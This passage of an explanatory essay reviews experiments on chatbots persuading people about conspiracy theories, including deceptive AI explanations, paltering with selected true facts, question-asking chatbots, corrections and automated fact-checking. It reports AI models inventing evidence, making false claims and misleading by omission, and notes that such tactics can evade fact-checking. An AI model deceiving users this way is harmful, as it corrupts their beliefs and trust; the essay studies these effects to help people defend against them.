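In the first two experiments, the models were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Gemini raised belief by 16 points even though nearly nine in ten of its claims were false, which would have been very unlikely if people had been recognising false premises. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, and this lowered belief by 14 points.

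In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments for conspiracies slightly stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor. Across all four experiments combined, though, people rated the AI somewhat higher when it had argued against the conspiracy.

Costello and colleagues think the size of individual changes suggests some advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because people started at 55 on average, and someone at 55 must reach 95 to rise by 40 points but only drop to 15 to fall by 40.

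People were also cautious about repeating what the chatbot had told them. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for it, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and by 4 points with Gemini. Perhaps people held their new beliefs tentatively, or worried about looking foolish. An experiment that measured only what people would say in public would have missed most of the chatbots' influence.

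People who trusted AI more were somewhat more swayed by its arguments. The gap in belief between people who had heard arguments for a theory and people who had heard arguments against it was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. But even in the quarter of participants whom the researchers estimated to be hardest to persuade, the gap was 17.5 points, so people who distrusted AI were still far from immune to its arguments.

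Short explanations can mislead people too. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate how true headlines or trivia statements were, from 1 to 5, before and after an AI labelled each one true or false. The AI's answer was wrong half the time, and some people also saw a reason for it. Wrong answers without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by a further 0.32. Wrong answers lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

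Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but the deceptive explanations may not have been better arguments. People who already lean towards the right answer have less room to change their rating when an honest explanation confirms it. The trivia statements also call for some caution, since one of the paper's examples labels "an aircraft's black box is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

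People evaluated the logic to some extent, since deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the reason didn't support the conclusion. But scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Trust in the AI increased the influence of answers given without reasons, and adding reasons did not detectably change how much trust mattered. Trust should have mattered less with reasons if readers had been able to judge them entirely for themselves, so they were probably taking the AI's word for the facts in the explanation.

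### Facts that a listener can't check

One participant in the experiments by Costello and colleagues thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o told the participant that it was and supplied invented evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% sure and was calling for people to stand up to those in power. After a second conversation, in which the model explained that aircraft trails are condensation, the participant's estimate fell to 10%.

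The conclusion would have been reasonable if the evidence had been real. A listener can tell that a leaked government document about spraying would support the theory, but not whether the document exists. In the first three experiments, the chatbots made about 12 or 13 substantive factual claims in each conversation. Checking them all at two minutes each would take around 25 minutes, while the conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted nine minutes on average.

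The number of claims also matters because weak evidence adds up. Suppose Andy thinks there is a 30% chance that heat pumps are cheaper, and a chatbot gives him 13 facts. He treats each as slight evidence, 1.2 times as likely if heat pumps are cheaper as if they aren't. Any one fact would raise his belief only to 34%, but if the facts are independent of each other, all 13 multiply his odds by nearly 11 and raise his belief to 82%. If the chatbot made them up, his belief should have stayed at 30%.

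A chatbot can mislead people by selecting true facts, so checking every fact wouldn't solve the problem. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. In about 15% of those conversations, however, the model didn't argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, where it did argue for the theory, belief must therefore have risen by about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the usual effect, even though the model made very few false claims.

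An AI can mislead people by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A listener who evaluates such an argument carefully may find nothing wrong with any step, because the AI has left out the information that would change their mind, such as an innocent explanation for the suggestive facts.

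Costello and colleagues found that accurate arguments against conspiracy theories changed belief by 3.1 points more than accurate arguments for them (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1), when they compared only conversations in which the model was willing to argue for either side. We would expect this if people can evaluate arguments but can only work with the facts they are given, but the advantage is small and barely distinguishable from zero.

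### Asking questions instead of giving answers

An AI could help people evaluate arguments by asking questions. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it simply explained. Judging logic is the part of evaluating an argument that people already do fairly well. Asking "does this follow?" won't tell them whether a document is real, although asking "how could you find out?" might prompt them to look.

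Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what doubts they had about it. Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they arrived at their beliefs without arguing against them. The study surveyed 2,036 Americans and selected those who agreed with a conspiracy theory. Some talked to the chatbot, some wrote down their doubts, and others wrote down their reasons for believing. All three groups became less convinced, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

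This doesn't show that the questions improved anyone's judgement. Another group wrote down their doubts about an ordinary claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell by about as much. Every group did some kind of reflection task, and the researchers had chosen statements that people initially agreed with, so the usual drift from high ratings towards milder ones could account for part of the fall. It could perhaps also explain the odd result that writing down reasons to believe a theory weakened belief in it. The beliefs of the most conspiracy-minded people did not change significantly in any group.

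A chatbot can also steer people by asking questions. Meyer and colleagues warn that somebody could use such a chatbot to make people doubt true beliefs. It wouldn't need to make any false claims to do this, so fact-checking wouldn't expose the manipulation.

### Hearing the other side

In the group experiments, people heard each other's objections. Discussion seems to help most when people share an aim but disagree about something, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. Conversations with chatbots often lack one of these conditions. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't disagree with the user, and a campaign's chatbot doesn't share the user's aim of finding the truth. A second AI could raise the missing objections.

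After an AI promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them, then had the model rebut its own false claims in another conversation. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, follow-up conversations left the effect of honest debunking intact, so they didn't simply make people doubt whatever they had heard last.

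Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the damage, and people did end up believing their theory less than when they started. But they were still about 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe it than people who had heard only arguments against it, whose belief fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points. The correction may have been less thorough than a full argument against the theory, because it dealt only with specific false claims. It also came immediately and began with an admission that the AI had been misleading people. A user who asks a second chatbot for the opposing case gets no such admission and may find the first chatbot more convincing.

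Even so, asking for the opposing case is a sensible precaution. It reveals what a one-sided argument left out, and it makes use of people's tendency to be stricter with arguments they disagree with. If Andy has come to favour a heat pump, he will probably look hard for flaws in the case for keeping his gas boiler. He should look equally hard for flaws in whatever persuaded him.

### Checking the premises

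Checking even a few of an argument's facts is useful. Suppose a chatbot has made 13 factual claims, three of them false, which is about what ordinary GPT-4o did when it argued for conspiracy theories. Someone who checks two at random has a 42% chance of finding a false one, and checking five raises the chance to 80%. One clear fabrication is a good reason to stop relying on the other claims, even if some of them are true. It is better to pick claims at random, or to pick the ones the conclusion most depends on, because the claims that look suspicious may not be the false ones.

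Software could do much of the fact-checking. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Costello and colleagues used a similar system. Both teams checked the claims for their own analysis and didn't show participants the results during the conversation, so these experiments didn't test how people would respond to a warning beside each false claim.

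The accuracy instruction gives some idea of what removing false claims could achieve. It reduced GPT-4o's influence in favour of conspiracy theories by about 60%, while the model's influence against them fell only from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that could be chance. Few measures tested so far have been this selective. But someone who wants to mislead people can leave the accuracy instruction out when writing a chatbot's instructions.

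It also worked partly because the model sometimes changed sides, and a fact-checking tool on the user's screen wouldn't cause that. Such a tool would have little to flag when a model misleads people with true facts. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. To protect people from these arguments, the tool would also have to find the relevant facts that the model left out.
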